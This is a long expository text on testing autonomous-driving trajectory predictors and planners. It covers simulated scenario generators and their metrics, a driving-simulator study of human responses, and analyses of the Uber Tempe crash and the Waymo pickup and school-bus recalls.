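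| Gap at cut-in | Planner with 0.5 s delay | Planner with 1.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | Crash | Crash |
| 12 m | No crash | Crash |
| 25 m | No crash | No crash |

The two planners' results differ only at the 12 m gap. Crash rates therefore depend heavily on the range of gaps tested. If the program picks gaps evenly between 2 m and 30 m, the slower planner crashes in half of the runs. If the tester raises the upper limit to 58 m, the same planner crashes in a quarter of them.

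The simplest pass criterion is that the cars don't collide. A planner that never moves the vehicle would meet it, so the tester also needs to check that the vehicle finishes its route and doesn't brake hard for no reason.

A program can sample the ranges at random, work through a grid of values, or focus on values that have already caused failures. The number of runs in a grid grows quickly as quantities are added. With ten values for each quantity, three quantities take 1,000 runs and five take 100,000.

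### Testing a predictor on generated traffic

Scenic is a programming language for writing templates for driving scenarios. *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (Indaheng, Kim and colleagues, 2021) uses it with the CARLA simulator to test trajectory predictors. In one program, a car is parked at the kerb, angled 10 to 20 degrees to the road. When the self-driving car comes within a set distance, the parked car pulls out into the self-driving car's lane. The program rejects any run in which the two cars start 20 m or more apart or the parked car never reaches the lane.

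The team wrote 25 programs, drawing on driving datasets and American crash statistics, and tested the predictor LaneGCN on five of them. One program simulates an oncoming car that turns left. Both cars travel at 7 to 10 m/s, with the self-driving vehicle starting 20 to 25 m from the junction and the other car 15 to 20 m away.

For each program, the team generated 120 scenarios with a sampler that favours values likely to cause failures but still samples others. LaneGCN received two seconds of motion and forecast six possible paths for the next 1.5 seconds. It failed a scenario if the lowest average error among the six paths was above 10 cm or the lowest final error was above 1 m.

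| Scenario | minFDE | Final error above 1 m | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle waits to turn right while a car crosses | 0.15 m | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| Vehicle turns left while a car goes straight on | 0.19 m | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Car overtakes the vehicle and moves back in | 0.39 m | 3.4% | 24% |
| Oncoming car turns left across the vehicle's path | 0.74 m | 31% | 36% |
| Oncoming car turns left into the road the vehicle is joining | 1.1 m | 49% | 51% |

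LaneGCN was much worse at forecasting cars that turned left. In the overtaking scenario, most of the failures came from the 10 cm limit, so a looser limit would have produced far fewer.

Indaheng and colleagues suggest that the left turns were harder because the movement is more complex. Another possible reason is that the program makes the turning car follow its route at a set speed, with no rule for giving way. LaneGCN was trained on real drivers, who often give way, so some of its errors may be predictions that would have been reasonable for a real driver.

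LaneGCN's forecasts also did not affect the vehicle, which followed the program's instructions. This is an open-loop test on simulated traffic, so it shows which movements LaneGCN forecasts badly but not whether those forecasts would cause a crash.

### Eight scenarios that often precede crashes

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *SafeBench*, put the driving model in control. They took eight situations from a list of common pre-crash scenarios by the American road safety agency NHTSA:

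- an obstacle on a straight road
- an obstacle during a turn
- a lane change
- passing another vehicle
- another vehicle running a red light
- an unprotected left turn
- a right turn
- a crossing where vehicles must negotiate who goes first

The team designed ten routes for each situation in CARLA, with different numbers of lanes, road signs and surroundings. Four algorithms then searched for starting positions or movements of other road users that would cause a crash.

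The team tested four driving agents trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives rewards. Each agent is named after its training algorithm. The overall score combines ten measures, including collisions, route completion and smoothness, and a higher score is better.

| Agent | Ordinary scenarios | Dangerous scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0.603 | 0.498 |
| SAC | 0.833 | 0.497 |
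| TD3 | 0.830 | 0.518 |
| PPO | 0.819 | 0.622 |

SAC had the best score in ordinary scenarios and the worst in dangerous ones, so the ordinary score was a poor basis for choosing a safe agent. In a separate breakdown of the dangerous scenarios, the collision rate was 83% for SAC and 60% for PPO.

The size of the drop is less informative because Xu and colleagues generated 3,140 scenarios and kept only the 2,352 in which at least two of these same four agents had crashed. Selecting scenarios this way can raise the crash rate by itself. If four agents each crashed at random in half of all scenarios, keeping only the scenarios with two or more crashes would raise the recorded crash rate from 50% to 64%. A fairer test would select scenarios with one set of agents and report results for another.

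These agents also received only the distance to the next point on the route, the vehicle's forward speed, its rate of turning, and a signal for a vehicle in front. They may therefore not detect a car running a red light from the side until that car is directly ahead. A crash in that case shows that the agent lacks a critical feature, not that it received the feature and ignored it.

### Rendered scenes for end-to-end planners

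An end-to-end planner needs camera images that change as it steers. The NeuroNCAP test produces these images from reconstructions of real nuScenes drives, with a stationary, oncoming or crossing vehicle added.

Impromptu-VLA's 76.6% crash rate on this test shows that it drives unsafely in these scenes. It doesn't show that the model ignored the inserted vehicle, because flaws in the rendered images could also have made it drive badly. Running the same scenes without the inserted vehicle would help separate these causes. Cercola and colleagues made this comparison in their closed-loop test of Alpamayo-1.5, and about one run in four ended in a front collision even without the added obstacle, so not every crash in the runs with the obstacle could be attributed to it.

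### Isolating what caused a failure

A tester can isolate the effect of a critical feature by running a scenario twice and changing only that feature. In a cut-in scenario, the other car changes lane in one run and stays in its lane in the other. If nothing else in the simulation varies, the vehicle being tested is in the same place in both runs until its planner first responds, so the lane change must have caused that response. Repeating the pair of runs with different gaps between the cars gives a curve showing how the response varies with the gap.

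Behavior after the first response is harder to interpret. A vehicle that has braked is in a different place and receives different input, and the cars behind it may have braked too. By the end of the run, a small difference in timing may have changed everything in the scene.

Testers can also search for scenarios that lead to a crash or other unsafe behaviour. In *LMM-enhanced Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2024) did this with Apollo 7.0, a complete self-driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Their method, LEADE, uses a model that interprets images and text to turn videos of uneventful human driving into simulated scenarios. It then varies the scenarios to find ones in which Apollo behaves unsafely, while keeping each road user's general behaviour the same as in the video.

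LEADE generated 1,000 scenarios from 100 videos in each run of the experiment. On average, Apollo behaved unsafely in about 150 of them (the paper gives both 143 and 167), compared with 79 when the team varied the scenarios at random. The team left out cases in which another road user's illegal action caused the problem.

Tian and colleagues then replayed each failure several times, removing one road user at a time. If the failure still happened, that road user was not essential. They sorted the failures into ten types, seven of which had two essential road users. In one type, Apollo waits to turn left while an oncoming car passes, then turns into the path of a second car close behind the first. The human driver in the original video waited for both cars.

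The team concludes that Apollo misjudged the second car's distance and speed. Removing road users from the simulation doesn't establish this, because the first car also affects the timing. Without the first car, Apollo might not have stopped at the junction and could have finished the turn before the second car arrived. The first car could therefore be necessary for the crash even if it didn't affect how Apollo judged the second. A tester could check this by starting Apollo at a standstill at the junction, with only the second car approaching.

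As with recordings, removing one road user at a time can also miss two cars that would each cause the crash alone.

### Changing one driver's behaviour

Many recorded scenes are safe only because somebody gave way. Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CounterScene*, look for the road user whose behaviour keeps a scene safe, then generate a version in which that road user behaves differently. Where paths cross, they score each candidate by

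$$s=\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{\Delta t+0.5}$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is its speed relative to the self-driving vehicle and $\Delta t$ is the difference in seconds between their arrival times at the crossing point. A car with a relative speed of 12 m/s that arrives 1 s apart from the vehicle scores 8. One with a relative speed of 15 m/s that arrives 4 s apart scores 3.3, so CounterScene would choose the first car.

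A world model then generates the new scene. World models learn from recordings how a scene develops over time. This one is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and turns it into paths for all road users in 100 steps. During these steps, CounterScene pushes the chosen car's path towards the crossing point and shrinks the difference in arrival times. After a share $p$ of the steps, from the halfway point onwards, the target difference is

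$$\Delta t'=\Delta t\,(1-p)$$

If a car originally arrived 2 s after the vehicle, its target gap is 1 s halfway through the steps and 0.2 s after 90% of them. CounterScene applies these targets only to the chosen car, and the world model determines how all other road users respond.

The team compared CounterScene with other generators on 100 nuScenes scenes. The table gives averages for runs of 8 to 10 seconds. The team measures realism by displacement, the average distance between the generated and recorded paths.

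| Generator | Collision rate | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| CounterScene | 22.7% | 1.88 m |
| STRIVE | 15.3% | 2.72 m |
| VAE | 13.3% | 3.09 m |
| CCDiff | 12.3% | 2.09 m |

Jing and colleagues treat CCDiff as the strongest competing method and emphasise the rise in collision rate from 12.3% with CCDiff to 22.7% with CounterScene. CCDiff has the next-lowest displacement after CounterScene, but STRIVE caused more collisions than CCDiff, and CounterScene's collision rate is about seven percentage points higher than STRIVE's. On 100 nuPlan scenes, CounterScene caused fewer collisions than CCDiff at 3 and 5 seconds, and both reached 40.2% at 7 seconds.

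All these rates come from the most dangerous of 16 attempts per scene. If a scene counts when at least one attempt ends in a collision, and the attempts are independent, a 1.6% chance of collision per attempt would produce a rate of 22.7%. The comparison between generators is still fair because each had 16 attempts.

The choice of car contributed little to the collision rate. With everything else the same, CounterScene's rule gave 11.0%, a random choice gave 10.0%, and a choice by time to collision gave 8.0%. The choice of car had more effect on displacement, which was 0.72 m with CounterScene's rule and 1.02 m with a random choice. An unsuitable car apparently has to move farther from its recorded path.

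Jing and colleagues base their selection on a risk formula that uses only speeds and timing, although they call the selection causal. To find out which road user keeps a scene safe, a tester would have to change each one's behaviour in turn and see which changes lead to a collision.

### Avoidable and unavoidable crashes

In the cut-in at the start of this section, any planner that relied on braking would crash at a gap of 3 m, so the crash doesn't show whether a planner is good or bad. A generator that searches only for collisions will produce many scenarios like this, since the easiest way to cause a crash is to leave the vehicle no room.

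Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR*, estimate whether a crash is avoidable while they generate the scenario. They define

$$V^*(s)=\min_{\pi}\max_{t}\,h(s_t)$$

where $s$ is the current state of the scene, $\pi$ is a way of driving the vehicle, and $h$ is −1 when the two cars are more than 30 cm apart and 16 when they are closer. The maximum picks out the worst moment of a drive, and the minimum picks the best way of driving. If $V^*$ is negative, the vehicle can avoid the other car by driving in at least one way.

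Nobody can calculate $V^*$ exactly for real traffic, so SaFeR estimates it with a network trained on 300,000 simulated interactions. At each half-second step, a traffic model ranks the other car's possible next movements by how natural they are, and SaFeR keeps the top 20. From these it picks the movement that brings the cars closest together while keeping $V^*$ at or below zero. If no movement meets this condition, it picks the one with the lowest $V^*$.

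The team measured the results in two ways on 1,000 Waymo scenes. They first counted collisions while the vehicle followed its recorded path without reacting. They then gave control to a planner that could react and counted how often it got through safely.

| Generator | Collides with a car that doesn't react | Reacting planner gets through |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% |
| SaFeR without the avoidability limit | 82.7% | 52.7% |
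| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% |
| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% |

A useful scenario should be dangerous if the planner does not react and safe if it reacts well. Safety alone is not enough, because a planner will also get through a scenario that contains no danger. If both rates cover the same scenes, at least 76.1 + 86.5 − 100 = 62.6% of SaFeR's scenarios meet both conditions. For ADV-BMT, the share is between 24% and 32%. SaFeR therefore produces at least 1.9 times as many useful scenarios, although it causes fewer collisions.

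Cui and colleagues infer that most of ADV-BMT's collisions are theoretically unavoidable. That goes too far, because the planner they used may have crashed in scenarios that a better one would survive. The same planner also drove the vehicle in some of the interactions used to train the network that estimates $V^*$, which may have favoured SaFeR in this comparison.

Whether a crash is avoidable also depends on when the scenario begins. Suppose a child steps out from behind a van 8 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s. Braking at 8 m/s² takes 14 m, so the car can't stop in time. At 5 m/s, it would stop in about 4 m, even with a half-second delay before braking. If the test begins when the child appears, the faster car can't stop in time whatever the planner does, so the result doesn't measure how good the planner is. Starting the test 50 m earlier shows whether the planner slows down for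 a van that could hide somebody.

### Scenario features and model features

With enough simulated runs, a tester can look for features that the unsafe runs have in common. In *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features*, Neelofar and Aleti (2022) analysed 28,946 tests of Apollo 5.0, of which 12,930 ended in a collision or an unsafe distance. They described each test by 61 features and selected the ten that best separated safe from unsafe outcomes. These included the vehicle's speed and braking, the state of the traffic light, the number of other road users, and the distance, speed and size of the nearest one.

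Some patterns involved combinations of features. Hard braking tended to go with unsafe outcomes when the traffic light was green or the road had no traffic light, but not when the light was red. Neelofar and Aleti suggest that traffic moves at full speed at a green light and can run into the back of a car that brakes suddenly.

These features describe the scenario and don't show which information Apollo uses to drive. A planner that ignored traffic lights could still crash more often under green lights, because the surrounding traffic would be moving faster. Conversely, a planner may rarely crash when the car ahead brakes because it relies heavily on that car's brake lights, which would then be a poor predictor of failure.

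The study also found that fast vehicles close to Apollo were mostly harmless if they were large. It attributes this to sensors detecting large vehicles more easily. This is plausible, but large vehicles may also appear in different places or make different manoeuvres. A tester could check whether size matters by replacing a lorry with a small car on the same path.

A list of risky scenario features is still useful for deciding what to simulate next. Neelofar and Aleti used theirs to train classifiers that predict, before a test runs, whether it will be unsafe, which saves time when simulations are slow.

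### Forecast accuracy and driving quality

Closed-loop tests can also show whether accurate forecasts lead to good driving. Da and colleagues connected three learned predictors (MTR, AutoBot and Wayformer) to the same planner, ran each combination in 9,059 scenes based on nuScenes, and scored the driving on safety, comfort and efficiency. They then calculated how closely the driving score followed the predictor's accuracy from scene to scene.

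They reversed the sign of displacement error so that a higher value means a more accurate forecast. A useful measure should then correlate positively with driving quality. Instead, the correlations were between −0.34 and −0.42 for all three predictors and all six versions of displacement error, meaning that the car tended to drive worse in scenes where the forecasts were more accurate.

The negative correlation came from efficiency and comfort. Forecast accuracy, measured by displacement error, was almost unrelated to collisions, with correlations of 0.00 to 0.12.

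Differences in speed between scenes could explain this result. On an open road, cars move fast, so errors in metres are large, but the vehicle can drive smoothly and make good progress. In a queue, errors are small because nobody moves far, but the vehicle keeps stopping and starting. Hard scenes that caused both large errors and bad driving would not explain the result, because they would make the correlation positive.

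The correlations compare scenes, not predictors, which matters when choosing a predictor. In this invented example, driving quality ranges from 0 to 1.

| Scene | Error of predictor A | Driving with A | Error of predictor B | Driving with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | 0.3 m | 0.5 | 0.5 m | 0.4 |
| Open road | 2.0 m | 0.9 | 2.5 m | 0.8 |

For each predictor, driving is better in the scene where prediction errors are larger, as in the results of Da and colleagues. But in both scenes, predictor A is more accurate than predictor B and leads to better driving, so a developer who chose between them by displacement error would choose correctly. A better test would compare predictors within the same scene, using more than three learned predictors and more than one planner.

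Da and colleagues propose another measure, ED-Eva, which rewards accurate forecasts in simple scenes and varied ones in critical scenes:

$$\text{score}=P_c\,D-(1-P_c)\,\mathrm{ADE}$$

Here $P_c$ is a network's estimate of the probability that the scene is critical, and $D$ measures how widely the predicted paths spread. The idea is that a planner at a busy junction needs to know everything another driver might do.

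ED-Eva correlated positively but weakly with driving quality for all three predictors. The correlations were 0.18 to 0.27, which account for only 3% to 7% of the variation in driving quality between scenes. Spread alone had correlations of −0.59 for MTR, 0.61 for AutoBot and −0.59 for Wayformer, so whether more spread goes with better or worse driving seems to depend on the predictor. As with displacement error, this experiment doesn't show whether the predictor with the highest ED-Eva score leads to the best driving.

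### How people respond to staged hazards

No recording shows what a driver would do in a constructed scenario. For *Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) recruited twelve volunteers to provide human responses in a driving simulator with a full car cab on a moving platform. One withdrew because of motion sickness.

While each volunteer drove through simulated traffic, a program picked the nearby car that posed the highest risk and made it brake suddenly, cut in or merge recklessly. This produced 1,879 usable events, and the volunteers crashed within five seconds in 38% of them.

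| Response | Share of events |
|---|---|
| Braked, then steered | 41% |
| Steered only | 34% |
| Steered, then braked | 20% |
| Braked only | 5% |

The volunteers steered in 95% of the events. Pass criteria based only on braking, like those in the cut-in example, could therefore label a crash as unavoidable when a driver might have steered round the other car. A model that predicts drivers will stay in their lane in an emergency would also often be wrong.

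The volunteers faced 2,088 events in 22.5 hours, including faulty ones that the team later removed. That is about one every 39 seconds, so the volunteers had good reason to expect trouble. They also knew that a crash couldn't hurt them. Drivers taken by surprise on a real road might react later and avoid risky swerves.

The program created each hazard at random, so the data don't show how different people respond to the same one. To get a reference range, testers would need to repeat a scenario with many drivers. If some drivers avoid the crash, it is avoidable, and their paths show the range of reasonable responses.

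The team also trained several predictors on these events and tested them on held-out ones. One measure was the share of collisions each predictor missed. MTR's most confident path missed 24%, and all six of its paths together missed 10%. A constant-velocity prediction missed 32%. The team's version of MTR, which also receives a risk estimate, reduced MTR's figures to 20% and 8%.

In the last second before a crash, the constant-velocity model was about as accurate as the best predictors. Its average error was 0.124 m with a single path, compared with 0.123 m for MTR's best path out of six. A car can't move far from its constant-velocity path in so little time, so short forecasts just before a crash are a poor test of whether a predictor accounts for the hazard.

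The paper contrasts MTR's error of 1.94 m in dangerous scenes with its error of 0.516 m in normal Waymo scenes. The higher figure covers only the events that ended in the latest collisions, and it comes from a model trained on a much smaller dataset. In the events without a collision, MTR's error was 0.888 m. Danger is therefore only one possible reason for the difference.

### Whether simulated road users respond to the right things

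Closed-loop results depend on how the other road users behave. If a planner brakes for a cut-in and the simulated driver behind fails to react, the test records a rear-end collision that an attentive human would have avoided. A planner that merges dangerously will look safe if simulated drivers give way too readily.

Scripted road users, like those in the Scenic programs, do only what the tester has written. Their faults are easy to find, but they can behave unnaturally. Learned traffic models copy recorded behaviour more closely, and developers usually assess them by how realistic the result looks overall. On a measure from Waymo's challenge for simulated road users, SaFeR's traffic model scored higher than the four other models in the comparison, with 0.773 on Waymo data and 0.676 on nuPlan, which it hadn't trained on.

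A good overall score doesn't show that simulated drivers react to the right features. Most recorded traffic is uneventful, so a model can reproduce typical speeds and distances without learning how people respond to a sudden hazard. Good scores on ordinary benchmarks have the same limitation for trajectory predictors, which are closely related to models of simulated drivers. For example, CounterScene's world model uses a network based on the design of SceneTransformer, one of the predictors whose errors changed in *Causal Agents* when testers deleted irrelevant road users. CounterScene's version was trained differently and for a different task, so it may not share this fault, but it isn't guaranteed to react only to relevant road users.

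CounterScene measures realism by comparing the generated paths with the original recording, so its score can't establish whether other drivers react realistically. If the chosen car no longer gives way, other drivers should depart from their recorded paths. A world model in which they carried on as before could score better on realism than one in which they braked.

Cui and colleagues argue that standard transformers spread some of their attention over irrelevant distant cars and map elements, so they added a module to SaFeR that subtracts this background attention. Without the module, the share of scenarios that the reacting planner got through fell from 86.5% to 72.0%. This suggests that the module improves the scenarios, but the amount of attention a model gives an object doesn't establish how much its output depends on that object. A more direct test would be to delete a distant parked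 car and check whether the simulated drivers change course.

Testers can run the same paired tests on a traffic model as on a planner. They can make the self-driving vehicle brake and check that the driver behind slows down, then delete a car in a distant car park and check that the driver doesn't react. They can also compare the model with the driving-simulator data. A model in which drivers respond to a cut-in only by braking would not match what the volunteers did. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation can't exactly reflect real conditions, and they consider tests on a physical track necessary before deployment.

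## Crash investigations, recalls and developers' own tests

Crash investigations and recalls sometimes reveal what driving software relies on. After a serious crash, American investigators can examine the vehicle's internal logs, and a company that recalls its software must describe the defect to the regulator. These records concern deployed systems rather than research models, but they cover only a handful of failures, and the company involved supplies much of the information.

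### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its own automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle's human operator looked down for about five of the six seconds before the crash, while a television show streamed on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US government's crash investigator, used the logs to work out what the system had detected and predicted.

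The system detected the woman 5.6 s before the impact but never predicted that she would walk across the SUV's path. It based its predictions on an object's goal and tracking history. The goal depended on the object's class and location, so a vehicle in a lane would normally have the goal of following that lane. The tracking history consisted of the positions where the sensors had already detected the object, and the software discarded it whenever the object's class changed. The software gave no goal to objects of the class "other" and treated them as stationary.

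| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
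| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The lack of a crosswalk also affected the prediction. The software gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, but it never classified this woman as one. The NTSB attributes both the missing goal and the misclassification to her location, because Uber's design made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk. This explains the missing goal, but it doesn't fully explain why the software kept changing her class between vehicle, bicycle and other.

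The critical feature was the woman's steady movement across the road. Judging by the lane widths in the NTSB's report, she walked about 9 m in those 5.6 s, or 1.6 m/s. A forecast that simply continued this movement would have put her in front of the SUV. At 3.9 s before impact, the SUV was 74 m away and travelling at 20 m/s. Fairly gentle braking, at a steady 2.7 m/s², would have stopped it in time.

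By 1.2 s before impact, the software could no longer avoid the pedestrian without exceeding its programmed limits. Uber had capped braking at 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could build up at 5 m/s³, so full braking would have taken 1.4 s to reach. The software also suppressed braking for one second while it checked for a false alarm. Even without that pause, the SUV could have slowed by only about 3.6 m/s before it hit her.

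A tester could have found the prediction fault with one recorded track of a person walking across a road. The tester would run the predictor on it four times, labelling the track as a pedestrian, a bicycle, a vehicle and an unknown object. The forecasts for the next second or two should differ little, because the movement is identical. Further runs would change the label partway through and add a crosswalk to the map. Just after a label change, Uber's software, as the NTSB describes it, would often have forecast that the person would stay still. Finally, the tester would run a track in which the person stops before reaching the vehicle's lane, to check that the predictor doesn't always forecast a crossing.

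Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, but this ordinary driving had not led Uber to correct the fault. The fleet's crash record also gave little warning, because in 33 of its 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit Uber's.

Prediction was one of several failures. The NTSB also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and that Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it.

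### Two simulations of the Tempe crash

Volvo later simulated how its own emergency braking would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles. The SUV slowed enough for her to get clear in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

Varying the pedestrian's movement makes this a better test than replaying one path, but the simulation assumed perfect sensors and that she walked in a straight line at constant speed. It shows that braking 1.4 s before impact could have prevented most versions of the crash, but it doesn't show whether Volvo's sensors would have recognised her at night. Volvo's pedestrian braking was also designed for speeds up to 43 mph, and the SUV was travelling slightly faster than that when braking would have begun.

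NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a different test, in which Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. This version kept an object's tracking history when its class changed. Uber reported that the new software correctly classified the woman 4.5 s before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 s before impact.

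The replay used the same scene that had exposed the fault, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different pedestrian on a different road. The new software also contained many other changes. If it recognised her as a pedestrian from the start and kept that classification, the replay didn't test whether keeping an object's history helps after its class changes. Running the old software with only the history change added would have isolated that change's effect.

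Uber said that its changes had not increased false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. A car at 45 mph has to act on forecasts made much further in advance, when it is harder to tell whether a pedestrian near the kerb is about to cross.

The NTSB noted that the United States had no federal safety standards or assessment procedures for automated driving systems. It recommended that NHTSA, the road safety agency, require developers to submit safety self-assessments, which were then voluntary. NHTSA would check them for safeguards such as monitoring the operator's attention. A developer could provide these safeguards without testing whether its path predictions depend on a crosswalk.

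### A pickup towed backwards

On 11 December 2023, two Waymo vehicles in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck in the centre turn lane was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and part of the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right, where the Waymo vehicles were approaching from behind. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody.

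Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, which led the company's software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which contains Waymo's formal description of the defect, adds that the wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned. As a result, the pickup stayed at an angle to the tow truck.

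Neither account gives the path that the software predicted. One possibility is that it relied too heavily on the direction in which the pickup's body pointed. A vehicle's body usually points along its path, so this is a useful feature in nearly all traffic. But suppose a predictor assumes that the pickup will move along the line of its body, which is at 15° to the road. At 10 m/s, it would forecast a sideways movement after two seconds of

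$$10\times2\times\sin 15^\circ=5.2\ \text{m}$$

That is more than the width of a lane, while the real pickup would not have moved sideways at all. A planner that relied on the forecast could plan for the lane to clear and drive the car into the pickup.

A constructed test would keep the pickup's movement along the road the same while turning its body in steps from 0° to perhaps 45°, first facing forwards and then backwards. The forecast should hardly change once the sensors have tracked the pickup for a second or two. The tester also needs a comparison scene in which a car at the same angle is changing lanes, because a predictor that ignored orientation would pass the first test but might recognise the lane change too late.

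Waymo described such encounters as exceptionally rare. But there were two collisions with the same towed pickup, which suggests that the software was likely to fail whenever it encountered this arrangement. How likely is very uncertain, because both collisions involved the same truck on the same day, and other Waymo vehicles may have passed it safely. Repeated tests of the same arrangement would give a better estimate of the failure rate.

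The company began installing a fix nine days after the collisions and later recalled the earlier software on 444 vehicles. It says it rigorously tested the fix, but its account doesn't describe the scenarios or results, so outsiders can't tell whether the new software handles other angles, trailers or tow trucks.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the bus's side. In autumn 2025, Waymo vehicles repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. In an Atlanta incident that NHTSA investigated, a vehicle stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off.

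Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles that December and explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included features that stop the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. It then sometimes determined that the waiting car was obstructing the school bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to get it out of the way.

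If this account is complete, the early departures required both the new prediction method and the older rule. The table shows the behaviour this account implies.

| | Old prediction method | New prediction method |
|---|---|---|
| **Avoiding obstruction takes priority** | Car stays stopped | Car sometimes drives on |
| **Waiting for the bus takes priority** | Car stays stopped | Car stays stopped |

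The fault could therefore count as a prediction error or a planning error. Waymo describes a change to the car's planning, so that it no longer prioritizes avoiding obstruction over waiting for the bus. The update also included other improvements around school buses, but Waymo doesn't mention correcting the mistaken prediction. If the prediction error remained, it could still affect the car in other situations.

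The case also shows why a developer needs to repeat old tests after each update. Waymo's system had driven over 100 million miles by July 2025, but those miles came before the new release. Waymo deployed it widely in mid-September and later traced the first known incident to 22 September. A developer can run the old and new releases on the same scene, with the same bus and traffic, and see which one drives on. Outsiders can't make this comparison because they don't have the software.

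### Incidents after the fix

Waymo finished installing the remedy on 17 November 2025. A week later, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had implemented a suitable fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented Waymo vehicles illegally passing its buses 19 times. Waymo's recall report lists 12 traffic citations but no collisions. Not every illegal pass leads to a citation, so the numbers of passes and citations need not match.

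NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on 6 November 2026 to find out whether the remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the remedy. The agency also intends to determine what caused these later incidents, so the query does not establish that the remedy failed.

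The problem may have become less frequent even though most of the incidents came after the fix. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. With invented totals of 12 incidents in the first two months and 18 in the next twelve, 60% would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 6 to 1.5. The real totals are confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny that examined the filing.

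A useful rate would divide the number of incidents by the number of times Waymo vehicles met a stopped school bus. It would also need to account for closer scrutiny after the first reports, which could have led people to notice more incidents. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. That could reflect better software, but citations also depend on how many buses the cars meet and whether anyone reports a violation.

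A later incident had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo vehicle that stopped for an oncoming school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote human assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven cars also passed the bus.

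The wrong answer helps to explain why the car left, but not why the car requested confirmation. Its cameras may have failed to detect the signals, or its software may have detected them and requested confirmation anyway. The public record doesn't show whether perception, prediction, planning or remote assistance was mainly at fault in the incidents after the fix, and those incidents may not all have had the same cause.

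### Testing a fix on varied scenes

Replaying the scenes that led to a recall checks whether the software still makes the same mistake in them. The January incident shows that the car can pass a bus for another reason, so developers also need to test changed versions of the scenes. Each condition in this table could affect whether the car waits.

| Condition | Versions to test |
|---|---|
| Bus signals | Active, inactive |
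| Direction of the bus | Same as the car, oncoming |
| Car appears to obstruct a priority vehicle | Yes, no |
| Other cars pass the bus | Yes, no |
| Remote assistant's answer | Correct, wrong, late, none |

All combinations make 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 64 scenes. The car should stay stopped in the 32 where the bus's signals are active, and drive on in the others when the road is clear. If the car fails only when it appears to obstruct a priority vehicle, the original fault probably remains. If it fails only after the remote assistant gives a wrong answer, the developer needs to change how much authority the assistant has. A more thorough set would also vary the weather, the bus's distance and when its signals come on.

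Waymo reported that the school-bus update passed validation before release, but its recall report doesn't describe the test scenes. The company may have tested all these combinations or very few. A useful public record would list the variations, the pass criteria and the results for both the old and the new software.

The same question of how widely a developer tests a fix applies to later recalls. In June 2026, Waymo decided to recall its software because of how it behaved around construction zones. Waymo told NHTSA that it started updating vehicles on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. In November, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. It isn't clear whether the closed-lane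 and construction-zone problems came from the same fault.

The police signals resemble the school-bus problem in that the car has to wait until somebody releases it. A tester could reuse most of the bus scenes, replacing the flashing lights with an officer's raised hand.

A car can also pass a test for the wrong reason. If it waits behind another vehicle that has stopped for the bus, it might be responding only to that vehicle. The tester can check by running the scene again without the other vehicle. If the car then drives past the extended stop arm, the other vehicle was what made it stop in the first run.
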